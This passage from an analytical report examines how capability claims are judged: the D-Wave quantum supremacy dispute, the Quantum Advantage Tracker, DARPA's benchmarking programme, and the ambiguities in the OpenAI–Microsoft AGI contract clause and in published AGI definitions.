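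Mauron and Carleo matched less. They wrote a formula for the quantum state with adjustable terms for pairs and groups of four spins, and a program adjusted the terms as simulated time advanced. They reported errors below 7% on diamond lattices of up to 128 spins, but only at 7 nanoseconds. Above 50 spins, they inferred the error from an internal measure of quality. They acknowledged that the annealer was still faster.

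### D-Wave's reply

In their *Comment on* Tindall's preprint, King, Nocera and colleagues (2025) called the simulations impressive and agreed that they narrowed the range of problems on which D-Wave could claim to be ahead, but denied that the work refuted the claim. Neither group of critics had attempted the biclique, the longest annealing times, the ±1 links or the four-spin statistic, and Tindall's group had stopped at 54 spins on cubic lattices. D-Wave's team also said that it had deliberately never claimed that square lattices were beyond classical computers. It estimated that a naive extension of Tindall's method would need hundreds of thousands of processor-years for the four-spin statistic on the largest problems, but acknowledged that faster methods might exist.

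D-Wave then tested the classical method. In *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor*, Nocera, Raymond and colleagues (2025) found that the method could beat the annealer when correlations were weak, but that its error rose steeply with longer annealing times and with ±1 links. In the hardest cases its estimates were worse than random sampling, and the loop corrections increased the error. Tindall's group had predicted that errors on the cubic lattice would fall beyond 54 spins, because the shortest loops disappear. Nocera and colleagues found no sign of this at 128 spins, and with ±1 links the error rose.

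At 128 spins the team had no exact answers, so they used the annealer as the reference. If the two methods' errors are independent, the squares of those errors add up to the square of the difference between the methods. For example, if the annealer is known to be off by 5% and the two methods differ by 13%, the classical method's error is about √(13² − 5²), or 12%. This assumes that the annealer stays as accurate on larger systems, which is part of what D-Wave wants to prove. The failures at 54 spins are stronger evidence, because the team had nearly exact classical answers there.

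The dispute became more public when *Science* published Tindall's paper on 21 May 2026. The Simons Foundation, which runs the Flatiron Institute, announced it under the headline *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy,' Opens New Research Directions*. D-Wave replied five days later that its result stood. Chief executive Alan Baratz said that overturning it "requires reproducing the full scope of our demonstration", including the hardest cases and all the measurements. D-Wave accepted that the new paper added large diamond lattices but said the other gaps remained. Chief development officer Trevor Lanting said the biclique and strongly linked three-dimensional problems were still beyond classical methods.

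D-Wave addressed its reply to investors as well as physicists. The press release gave the company's stock ticker and warned readers not to rely unduly on its forward-looking statements when making investment decisions. The original claim had made what Scientific American's *For Quantum Computing, Pressing the Advantage Is a Risky Proposition* called a "stock-market splash". The shares fell 5.37% on the day of the reply, after rising nearly 50% in two days, according to the trading platform MEXC. Simply Wall St's *D Wave Quantum Faces Supremacy Scrutiny While Securing New Federal Backing* reports that D-Wave also secured federal defence funding around then, so the price movements are weak evidence of what investors thought of the simulations. They show how much money was at stake while both sides argued about the word "overturned".

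### The gaps narrow

Within a month, Sels (2026), one of Tindall's co-authors, responded on the biclique with *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses*. The method replaces each quantum spin with an ordinary rotating arrow, gives the arrows random starting directions that imitate quantum uncertainty, and averages over many runs. It works well on a biclique because each spin has so many neighbours that their influences average out. Sels reproduced the four-spin statistic at annealing times up to D-Wave's maximum of 40 nanoseconds, and found a scaling exponent of 5.96, where theory predicts 6. The method needs little enough computation to extend to tens of thousands of spins.

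Sels left out the dimers, which he considered a feature of D-Wave's hardware, not of the problem. He could check individual cases against exact answers only on graphs of up to 16 spins. The match there was over 99% at short and medium annealing times and a few per cent worse at long ones. A strict reader could therefore say he solved a slightly different problem.

Wiersema (2026), in *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo*, left less room for that objection. Wiersema now works at the Flatiron Institute but co-authored D-Wave's original paper. He used an improved version of Mauron and Carleo's approach, and his error was close to the annealer's on all four lattices, at 7 and 20 nanoseconds, wherever nearly exact answers existed. On a biclique of 72 spins, too large for such answers, his results differed from the annealer's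 by about 7.6%. But his simulations took hundreds of GPU hours, while the annealer takes seconds. The largest systems still needed too much computation, and he did not try ±1 links. He wrote that his findings "sharpen, rather than settle" the question of quantum advantage.

D-Wave had presented the biclique as the most complex lattice, and Tindall's method couldn't handle it, but it turned out to be easy for Sels's. How hard a problem is depends on the method, so a critic should be free to use a different method for each part of a bundle. The claim was that classical computers can't do these things, so it would still be false if they needed three programs to do them.

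### Reproduce everything, or anything

D-Wave demanded a full reproduction before the critics appeared. It wrote in the 2024 preprint that rival methods must match the annealer "for all models" and reproduce the scaling "up to the largest experimentally achievable sizes". D-Wave therefore does well on the test of whether a developer announced its wording before the result.

D-Wave's defense is also logically sound if the claim means that *some* of these simulations are beyond classical computers. A single such simulation would make the claim true, so a critic would have to reproduce all of them to refute it. But The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave CEO Responds to Criticisms About Quantum Supremacy Claim* quotes Baratz making a broader claim in 2025, "We have shown quantum supremacy on complex materials simulation problems." Most people would take that to cover such problems in general. D-Wave could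 therefore advertise the broad claim and defend only the narrow one when critics challenged it.

The demand is also almost impossible to meet. Four lattices, two kinds of link and three kinds of measurement make 24 combinations, not counting sizes and annealing times. A critic who matched 23 would still not have reproduced the full scope. The scope can also grow, because "experimentally achievable" depends on D-Wave's newest machine, so the company can keep adding cases and never have to concede. After Tindall's preprint appeared, D-Wave extended its cubic simulations from 432 spins to 3,367. King and colleagues added that it would be easy to design lattices on which Tindall's method fails.

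The opposite standard, under which a critic wins by reproducing any part of the result, is no better. Mauron and Carleo first targeted the sparsest three-dimensional lattice at the shortest annealing time, where D-Wave's team had expected classical methods to do well. The Simons Foundation came close to applying this standard in its headline. Its article described square, cubic and diamond lattices but not the biclique, and said the researchers had solved "the problem" on a laptop. Tindall and colleagues were more careful, stating in their paper which lattices they simulated and where they only equalled the annealer.

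Such a standard would also penalize developers for checking their work. D-Wave included small and easy systems because those are the only ones with known answers. If matching one of them refuted the whole claim, developers would be better off publishing only results that nobody can verify.

### Listing the parts

A developer can avoid both problems by listing the separable parts of its claim and stating what would defeat each one. D-Wave could have published something like the first two columns below in March 2025. In the third column, "stands" means that no published simulation appears to have met the condition by early December 2026.

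| Part of the claim | What would defeat it | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond lattice, evenly spread links, two-spin correlations | The annealer's accuracy on small systems and correct scaling on large ones | Defeated by Tindall and colleagues |
| Cubic lattice, same links and measurement | The same | Matched up to 54 spins; stands for larger systems |
| Biclique | The same, with dimers | Largely defeated by Sels and Wiersema together |
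| Links of ±1 on cubic and diamond lattices | The same | Stands |
| Four-spin statistic on cubic and diamond lattices | Correct scaling on large systems | Stands |
| Running time | Equal accuracy in equal time | Stands; Wiersema needed far longer |

The square lattice is missing because D-Wave says its claim never included it. Readers could easily have missed that, since the preprint's conclusion names all four lattices right after the claim of "computational supremacy". With a list, D-Wave could have withdrawn the diamond entry in 2026 and kept the rest, and the Simons Foundation could have announced exactly which entry had been overturned. Without one, it was too strong to say that the whole claim was "overturned", and by the autumn it was also too strong to say that it "stands".

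A developer could pad its list with obscure entries so that some always survive criticism. To prevent this, the developer should also state which entries its headline claim depends on. If D-Wave's headline claim is about materials in general, losing one realistic lattice should be enough to narrow it. An entry added later should count as a new claim with its own date, and the developer should not use it to defend an old one. Some entries also depend on the same evidence, so if a critic showed that the annealer becomes less accurate on large systems, every entry that relies on those systems would be in doubt.

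A contract can attach a separate payment to each entry. The cooperative could split its million euros into 250,000 for each of the four crops. If a crew then beat the robot on carrots, the company would lose a quarter of the money, and nobody would have to decide whether the robot "outperforms human weeders".

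## Who judges a claim

In the weeding contract, an agronomist whom both sides choose decides whether the robot has passed. Quantum computing has no such agreed judge, and six kinds of judge have assessed its claims so far.

| Judge | What it can see | Who pays it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Everything, including failed runs | Its investors and customers | What to announce and what to withdraw |
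| Journal referees | The manuscript and any data the authors share | Usually nobody | Whether to recommend publication |
| Rival firms | Published circuits and data | Their own investors and customers | Nothing formally, but they can publish a refutation |
| Independent simulation groups | The same | Universities, charities and public grants | The same |
| The Quantum Advantage Tracker | Whatever submitters post | The institutions that take part, IBM among them | Whether a claim counts as a live candidate |
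| DARPA, the US defence research agency | Confidential designs, plans and hardware | The US government | Whether a firm gets the next contract |

The vendor knows the most about its claim and has the strongest reason to judge it generously, but it can still be strict. In November 2025 IBM wrote that the field had not yet achieved quantum advantage, because nobody had met the criteria in its definition. Eight months later IBM announced its three demonstrations. IBM made both judgments itself, and PostQuantum pointed out that the second rested on three preprints.

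Referees can demand more evidence, but they assess one manuscript at one moment. Authors also have some influence over who reads it. Quantum's *For Authors* guidelines let physicists suggest referees and name others to avoid. This can keep feuds out of the review, but it can also exclude the person most likely to know a classical shortcut. Publication also settles less than readers of a press release may think. *Science* published D-Wave's claim in March 2025 and the main challenge to it 14 months later, and neither decision committed the journal to a view on who was right.

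### Giving the two sides to different people

In his section of *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms*, the Tufts University physicist Peter Love calls establishing quantum advantage "an inherently adversarial problem". A fair comparison needs the best quantum method and the best classical one, and a single group rarely has the skill to produce both. A group that builds quantum computers also has little motive to work hard on classical programs that would show its machine isn't needed. Love concludes that different groups should develop the two methods. He notes that this already happens, but without any agreed procedure for making or challenging a claim.

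One of his suggestions is the *registered report*, which other sciences use to make results more reproducible. A team would publish its target calculation and quantum method, and share them with classical groups, before running the experiment. If one of those groups solved the problem quickly, the team could choose a harder target before putting effort into the wrong one. IBM's July 2026 line circuit would have been a good candidate, because outsiders found a way to simulate it within weeks of the announcement. Registration would have let them do that work before the press release. The drawback for the firm is that its rivals learn its plans.

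Love also looks for a way to pay critics. He describes a market in which a security pays $1 if someone solves a particular problem by a set date. A price of ten cents means traders think a solution is unlikely. At that price, a programmer who knows how to solve the problem could buy 10,000 securities for $1,000, publish the solution and collect $10,000. The market needs a trusted source of problems, since whoever writes a problem may have hidden a solution in it. Love's own version would use tokens instead of money. Tokens would give critics credit for their work but wouldn't pay for much computing time.

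For now, many of the critics work for rival firms, which have the skill, the equipment and a strong motive to check claims. Their bias often matters less than one might expect. For example, anyone could repeat Quantinuum's gate count for IonQ's benchmark, so nobody had to take it on trust.

Rivals' bias does more harm when they choose which claims to test. Suppose ten firms each make a claim, and rivals test four and refute three. The rivals probably picked claims that looked weak or threatened their own sales, so we can infer little about the other six from that failure rate. Leaving those six untested also doesn't mean the rivals accept them. Rivals also share some interests. Every firm that sells quantum computers gains if investors believe the field has achieved quantum advantage, so the firms may all stay quiet about a weakness they share.

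Independent groups such as the Flatiron Institute don't sell machines, but they have methods to promote, which gives them more reason to challenge famous claims than obscure ones. They also work with the vendors. Flatiron researchers share tracker entries with IBM and Algorithmiq, and the three critics who simulated IBM's line circuit became co-authors of the revised paper. This cooperation probably speeds up corrections, but it leaves fewer experts with no stake in the result.

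### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

IBM, the Flatiron Institute and two quantum software companies, Algorithmiq and BlueQubit, helped launch the tracker in November 2025. Algorithmiq's *Quantum computers model complexity of materials in significant step towards quantum advantage* (2025) described it as "overseen by the academic community". That description is generous, because three of the tracker's four founders are companies. A few months later it had 30 submissions, with experiments on IBM and Quantinuum machines, according to IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker*.

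The procedure in Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Submit your quantum advantage candidate* works as follows:

1. The submitter chooses one of three kinds of problem. The answer can be a physical quantity with rigorous error bars, an upper limit on a system's lowest energy (where a lower limit beats a higher one), or something that a classical computer can check.
2. The submitter posts the files that define the problem, at least a page on why it is not trivial, at least a page on the method and result, and details of the hardware and running time.
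3. Reviewers discuss the entry in public on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They can ask the submitter to try another classical method.
4. If the quantum result seems to challenge the leading classical methods, the entry becomes an *active candidate*. It may instead become a *baseline benchmark*, which is only a reference point, or stay pending.
5. If a later classical method closes or reverses the gap, the entry can be reclassified as *superseded*.

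The guide calls the reviewers independent but doesn't explain how they handle conflicts of interest. IBM reports that the same organisations are both submitters and reviewers.

The site has worked well for *peaked circuits*, which look random but are designed so that one output string is far more likely than the rest. The designer knows the string, so checking an answer is easy. In October 2025 BlueQubit reported that a Quantinuum machine had found the string in about two hours, and estimated that its own classical method would need 3.2 million years. By December an IBM machine could solve related circuits of 5,000 gates in under 12 minutes, compared with an estimated four months for BlueQubit's classical methods. By February new classical programs needed between a few seconds and an hour.

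Quantum Advantage Tracker listed two results submitted by IBM for the same 49-qubit circuit. IBM's quantum processor took 633 seconds, plus 197 seconds of classical processing, while a classical program took 38 seconds on a single GPU.

Quantum Advantage Tracker works less well when nobody knows the correct answer. In May 2026, all 14 estimates of physical quantities on its list had "N/A" in place of the required error bounds, which leaves reviewers no firm way to tell whether a classical method has matched the quantum result. On a 49-qubit circuit with 648 gates, the quantum computer gave 0.824 in 4,260 seconds and a classical tensor network method gave 0.822 in 149 seconds, which looks like a classical win. On a version with twice as many gates, the methods disagreed too much for anyone to tell which had won.

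Matteo Rossi, Algorithmiq's chief technology officer, told StorageReview in July 2026 that the company's model "has withstood open challenge for eight months and counting". Surviving a challenge is good evidence if many skilled people have tried and everyone knows what would count as success. The tracker pays nobody to try, and the standard for success is vague without error bounds.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a count of superseded entries. The peaked circuits are the clearest example of one, and IBM's line and ring circuits would probably qualify too.

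The Quantum Advantage Tracker has no status for a claim that has been established. Its *Benchmarking quantum advantage* describes active candidates as "the highest bar", and even those need further testing. The lack of a final status is scientifically sound, because Love writes that advantage will come when, among other things, "classical ingenuity has been exhausted", and no reviewer could observe that. But it leaves the vendor to announce a win, as happened in July 2026.

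### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA's programme began in July 2024. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) 2026 Announcement* (2025) sets the goal of determining whether any approach can achieve "utility-scale operation" by 2033, meaning that a machine's computational value exceeds its cost. The goal is not to test whether today's machines beat classical computers at some task. The stages below come from DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), the call for new entrants.

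| Stage | What the testers examine | Expected length | Most a firm can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the concept for the machine is plausible | 6 months | $1 million |
| B | The research plan, its risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | 12 months | $15 million |
| C | Whether the machine can be built as designed and work as intended | About 36 months | $300 million |

In Stage C, DARPA's payments in any year can cover at most half of what the firm spends on developing the machine that year, so the firm must fund the rest from other sources.

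Stoutimore (2025), in *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*, counted more than 290 experts at 11 organisations besides DARPA, doing the work of 137.5 full-time staff. Physicists examine the riskiest parts of a design, engineers examine the whole system, and a third group estimates what the machine would be useful for. In Stage A they grade items such as the noise model, supply chain and cost analysis on a five-step scale from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds". Outside critics cannot see most of this.

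In return, the testers sign strict agreements on secrecy and conflicts of interest. An organisation that DARPA pays to test may be barred from entering its own machine. DARPA intends to report successes to US government agencies, but has made no similar commitment to the public. It told applicants that it does not expect to stop them from releasing their own data, while any limits on publishing the testers' feedback are subject to negotiation. Outsiders may therefore see a firm's best figures without the testers' assessment of them.

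DARPA does publish a list of the firms in each stage. As of 8 October 2026, six were in Stage C. Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ had just moved up from Stage B, while Microsoft and PsiQuantum had come through an earlier pilot programme. Seven firms were in Stage B: Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing and Xanadu. Google and the French company Quandela were in Stage A.

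Five firms on Stoutimore's July 2025 list are missing: Alice and Bob, Atlantic Quantum, HPE, Oxford Ionics and Rigetti. They may not all have failed. IonQ has since bought Oxford Ionics, Google has taken over Atlantic Quantum, and DARPA removes a firm that has finished one stage until it signs a contract for the next. The list gives no reasons, so a reader can't tell whether a firm was rejected or delayed.

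Firms naturally present a promotion as an achievement. IBM (2026) announced its own in a press release that emphasised the independent experts who would test its technology. Those experts will do most of that testing in Stage C, which has only just begun. Stoutimore, who now manages the programme, described Stage C as "where we begin moving from plans to proof" (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). Six firms have qualified for this hard test, but none has passed it yet.

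DARPA is more independent than any vendor or rival, but it has interests of its own. It pays the firms it judges. Its parent department announced a conditional loan commitment of $150 million to PsiQuantum in the same week as the promotions, according to Newsroom America. DARPA has also publicly forecast that at least one firm will more likely than not succeed by 2033, so failing them all would be slightly embarrassing. But the US government may want to buy such a machine, which would give it good reason to find out whether the machine works.

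### Stretching "value exceeds cost"

DARPA's definition doesn't settle which value or which cost to count, though it sounds strict because it uses money. Suppose a quantum computer costs $600 million to build and run for five years, after $2 billion of research. It designs a catalyst worth $1 billion to a chemical company. A classical supercomputer could have designed a slightly worse one worth $700 million.

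| How the firm counts | Value | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catalyst, against building and running the machine | $1 billion | $0.6 billion | Pass |
| The same, with research included in the cost | $1 billion | $2.6 billion | Fail |
| Only the improvement over the classical catalyst | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | Fail |
| Hoped-for savings across the industry over 20 years, with research included | $5 billion | $2.6 billion | Pass |

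The third row matters most, because the one-line definition doesn't require a comparison with the best classical alternative. DARPA itself notes in the call for entrants that, for most suggested uses of quantum computers, nobody has completed a rigorous comparison of this kind.

The firm also helps decide how value is measured. When asked how it would define computational value, DARPA said it would generally measure value in dollars and expected applicants to describe how to quantify it. Applicants can start from many large figures. For example, Stoutimore's slides list the pharmaceutical market at $145 billion, and one per cent of that exceeds the $1 billion that the same slides associate with "industrial utility".

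Even the goal is somewhat flexible. When asked about a machine that would be useful to the military but not to industry, DARPA said it was interested in both kinds of use. A machine that breaks an enemy's codes might be very valuable, but it would have no market price. The target year stayed at 2033 in the 2025 and 2026 documents. However, DARPA is testing whether a firm *can* reach the goal by then, so a firm could pass years before it has a working machine.

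A firm can't stretch the definition on its own, because DARPA's experts also estimate the machine's usefulness and can reject the firm's calculations. Some looseness also makes sense in a research programme that has to assess very different machines. But the protection comes from the experts rather than the wording, so an investor who copied the definition into a contract without hiring similar experts would get very little protection.

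### Public circuits and private machines

Anyone can try to refute a claim about a published circuit. If a program finds the right string for a peaked circuit in 38 seconds, it doesn't matter who wrote the program or who paid them, because others can run it again. But these attempts can only count against a claim. A circuit that survives may be hard, or the right person may not have been interested enough to try it yet.

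DARPA's testers can reach a favourable verdict, and they can examine things that can't be learned from a circuit file, such as whether a supplier can make enough of a critical part. But outsiders have to trust their judgment. If the testers accepted an inflated estimate of a machine's value, the Flatiron Institute could not discover the mistake by writing a better program. The public would likewise have to trust a panel of experts who verified AGI in private.

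A finished machine would partly solve the problem, because its owner could test it on a task with an easily checked answer. If it factored a 2,048-bit number of the kind used in encryption, anyone could multiply the factors to confirm the result. That would show what the machine can do, but not that its value exceeds its cost. To show that, DARPA would need to publish the costs it counted, the classical method it used for comparison and how it estimated the value. It could do so without revealing how any firm builds its qubits.

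## AGI as a trigger in contracts

OpenAI and Microsoft put a capability milestone in a contract, whereas quantum computing firms have mostly fought over theirs in papers and press releases. From 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. By 2025, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, also depended on this.

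The companies changed the terms several times and published only some of them.

| Version | How the public knows | Who could declare AGI | Who gained from a declaration | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Published | Anyone | Nobody; no money was attached | Nothing |
| Licence for technology before AGI, 2019 | Announcement published; contract released in court in 2026 | OpenAI's board | OpenAI | Nothing |
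| Profit test, 2023 | Press reports | Reportedly OpenAI alone | OpenAI | Profits already made, but not the ability to make them |
| Expert panel, October 2025 | Published summary | OpenAI, if the panel agreed | Mostly OpenAI | The panel's verdict, but not its criteria |
| "Unchanged" definition, February 2026 | Published statement | As before | As before | As before |
| Fixed dates and a cap, April 2026 | Published summary | Nobody needs to | Nobody, under this agreement | The dates |

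### From charter to expert panel

OpenAI published its definition of AGI in its charter in April 2018. No payment depended on the definition, so its vagueness did little harm. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would cover its computing costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI stayed secret until the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's charter has nearly the same wording but refers to "systems" in the plural. Ten specialised programs, each better than people at a different tenth of the economy's work, might together satisfy the charter,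 but OpenAI would have to argue that they were one system to satisfy the contract.

Court documents reviewed by GeekWire show that a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration that its own board would make. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, The Information reports, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

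*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 press report on an undisclosed 2023 agreement that set a profit test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems "have the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

This test replaced capability with profit, which also depends on prices, costs and competitors. A company with a mediocre model could earn $100 billion from advertising, while a company with a brilliant one might earn nothing because its rivals sold something similar for less. The test made more sense as a financial arrangement, because Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI was at least able to earn what it had promised its investors.

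The word "ability" weakened the protection that the profit test offered. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* describes the threshold as a model that *generates* $100 billion, which accountants could check. A claim that a model is able to generate that much is a forecast, and OpenAI would have had the best data for making one. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. If that power covered the profit test, OpenAI could have declared AGI based on its own forecast.

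The threshold may also have been rising. GeekWire reports from the trial that a January 2023 Microsoft memo projected a return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, with a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. If the total for all early investors grew at the same rate, a $100 billion threshold would have risen to $207 billion after four years.

By 2025 each company could block something the other wanted. OODA Loop reports that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach the benchmark. According to GeekWire, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a more conventional company, and a funding round led by SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. OpenAI could benefit from the clause without declaring AGI, because it could use the power to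 do so as a bargaining chip in the negotiations.

Under the terms OpenAI (2025) summarised that October, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end the revenue share and cut short Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its licence for models and products until 2032, even for models built after AGI. Nolan calls the panel a win for Microsoft, but the licence was probably a bigger one, because it removed most of the damage a premature declaration could do.

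The panel was a better judge than OpenAI's board, but the companies did not publish an improved test for it to apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out that the companies had named neither the panel's members nor its criteria. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, Nadella and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition of AGI.

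The published summary also ties different consequences to different events. Microsoft's exclusive rights last "until" AGI. The revenue share lasts until the panel *verifies* AGI. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself, limits on its computing power apply until AGI is *declared*. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had disagreed, the terms in the summary, read literally, would have released Microsoft from the computing limits, kept the revenue share in place and left the exclusive rights in doubt. The summary does not address this case, though the full contract may.

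Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI does not appear to have followed this with a formal declaration. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Since the contract was still secret, readers could not tell whether that definition was the charter's phrase, the profit test or both.

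Two months later, the companies removed the trigger. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the company pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

### The charter's phrase, word by word

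A panel that had to apply the contract's definition would have needed to settle almost every word of it.

**"Humans."** Reuters notes that advanced systems have passed average human scores in visual reasoning, English comprehension and competition mathematics. Most adults can't solve competition problems, so beating their average is weak evidence that a system could replace a mathematician. An employer would compare the system with the person who would otherwise do the job. Suppose a system translates legal contracts better than 60% of professional translators. It easily beats the average adult and narrowly beats the median professional, but it loses to the best translators and perhaps to an ordinary translator working with an editor.

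The humans' tools matter as much as their skill. If the translator may use the system being tested, the system can outperform the translator only when the translator's changes make its work worse. If the translator may use last year's AI, the human standard rises every year. A translator with only a dictionary provides a stable standard, but few clients would hire one. The farmers' cooperative avoided this problem by specifying workers with hoes as its standard. A contract about AGI could similarly specify the tools that professionals used on a particular date.

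A developer could also weaken the human baseline by recruiting people who have little reason to try, or by giving them ten minutes for a task that normally takes a day. Untuned classical baselines made some quantum models look good in a similar way. A fair test would pay people for good work and report how much time they had.

The contract doesn't say whether "outperforms" means better, faster or cheaper. A system that makes slightly more mistakes than an accountant at a hundredth of the price outperforms the accountant on cost but not on quality. Averages can also mislead. A system might do better bookkeeping than a person for 99 clients but delete the records of the hundredth, and most businesses would then prefer the person.

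Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work depends on what you count. In the invented economy below, there are four kinds of work, and AI outperforms people at only one of them.

| Kind of work | Share of distinct tasks | Share of hours | Share of wages | Does AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and analysis | 60% | 30% | 45% | Yes |
| Managing people | 10% | 10% | 20% | No |
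| Caring and teaching | 10% | 25% | 15% | No |
| Physical work | 20% | 35% | 20% | No |

AI wins at 60% of the tasks, so the developer has reached AGI if it counts tasks, but not if it counts hours (30%) or wages (45%). If the developer persuades the panel that "work" means only work done at a desk or in conversation, AI's share of wages rises to 56%, which is enough to pass, and its share of hours rises to 46%, which is not. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, although many later definitions do.

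**"Economically valuable work."** AI changes wages, which seem the natural measure of value. Suppose AI in the invented economy starts doing the writing and analysis for a tenth of the old price. Spending on that work falls from 45 units to 4.5, while spending on the rest stays at 55. The share of work, by value, at which AI outperforms people drops from 45% to 8%, although its abilities haven't changed. A contract could prevent this by using the wages of a fixed year, such as 2018, but the test would ignore any occupation that appeared later. Wages also leave out unpaid work, such as caring for a relative.

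The term "highly autonomous" is open to dispute. If a system drafts a contract in one minute and a lawyer spends an hour checking it, the developer may call that hour quality control, while its opponent may call it supervision. A usable test would state how long the system must work alone, who sets its tasks and how many times a person may step in. It should also count the time people spend repairing the results.

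OpenAI's test *GDPval* (2025) covers part of the phrase. It sets tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Expert work is a strong comparator, and the tasks resemble real assignments. However, OpenAI's headline scores count ties as well as wins, and a tie doesn't show that the AI outperformed the expert. The tasks also come with full instructions, and the system answers in one go, so the scores are weak evidence of autonomy. The occupations mostly involve work on a computer.

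Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect tests. Reuters asks whether anyone can measure this kind of performance without deploying a system, and what happens if laws or ethical concerns slow its use. For example, a system might be able to outperform most doctors in a country that doesn't allow it to treat patients. OpenAI could use laboratory tests to claim it had met the threshold if the contract counts ability, but a regulator could delay that claim for years if the contract counts only actual use.

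### Definitions a panel could have borrowed

The panel could have used a definition that researchers had already published. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, defines levels of performance relative to skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as general, a system must reach its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. On each task, the system is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with fluent, literate adults.

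This defines "which humans" far better than the charter does. But Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks open, so OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to agree on one. They would also have had to agree on a level, since a "competent" and a "superhuman" system might arrive many years apart. A developer that wanted to pass early would argue for the lower level and for tasks that resemble its training data. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "emerging", the lowest level for AI, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, but that rating is now too old to be of much use to a panel.

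Companies also create their own scales of AI capability. In 2024 OpenAI defined five levels, the last of which is AI that can do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) observed that DeepMind's scale doesn't include that achievement. A panel that let each developer use its own scale could not compare their claims.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing, speed and several kinds of memory, and weights each at 10%. As of October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. Models have improved a great deal since then.

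Scores for each ability show a panel what a system lacks, but the total can hide it. A system with full marks on nine abilities but no long-term memory, a condition Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia, would score 90%. If a contract set the pass mark at 90%, that system would count as AGI even though it would forget everything it learned on the job. A minimum score for each ability would prevent this.

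Developers can also make up for a missing ability without building it. For example, a program can paste a user's whole history into each request, so that the model seems to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that conceals the weakness. A customer might reasonably disagree, because the customer cares whether the product remembers. The contract would have to specify whether the test applies to the model alone or to the model with its surrounding software. This choice can matter a great deal, since Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points.

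Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and co-author of *Levels of AGI*, uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. He has suggested a two-stage test. First, the system must match typical human performance on a large collection of tasks. A team of examiners then spends months looking for a cognitive task that a typical person can do and the system can't. If they fail to find one, the system passes.

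The second stage is hard to prepare for because the developer doesn't know what the examiners will try. It is an open set of challenges, like the one that suits quantum claims. The result still depends on who the examiners are, how long they have and how much access the developer gives them. The developer could also fix each failure as soon as someone finds it and claim a pass a week later, unless every fix restarts the search. Conversely, one odd failure on a visual puzzle could block a system that does most office work better than people. Legg's test gives only a pass or a fail, so there is no current score to report.

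None of the three definitions matches the one in the contract. A system that matched typical people at every cognitive task would be a minimal AGI, but specialists do much of the paid work, and the system might do it worse than most of them. A system could also outperform people at most paid work and fail Legg's test because it couldn't do a few things that any child can do. The panel's choice of definition could therefore have decided the outcome before the panel looked at any evidence.

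### Amazon's hidden milestone

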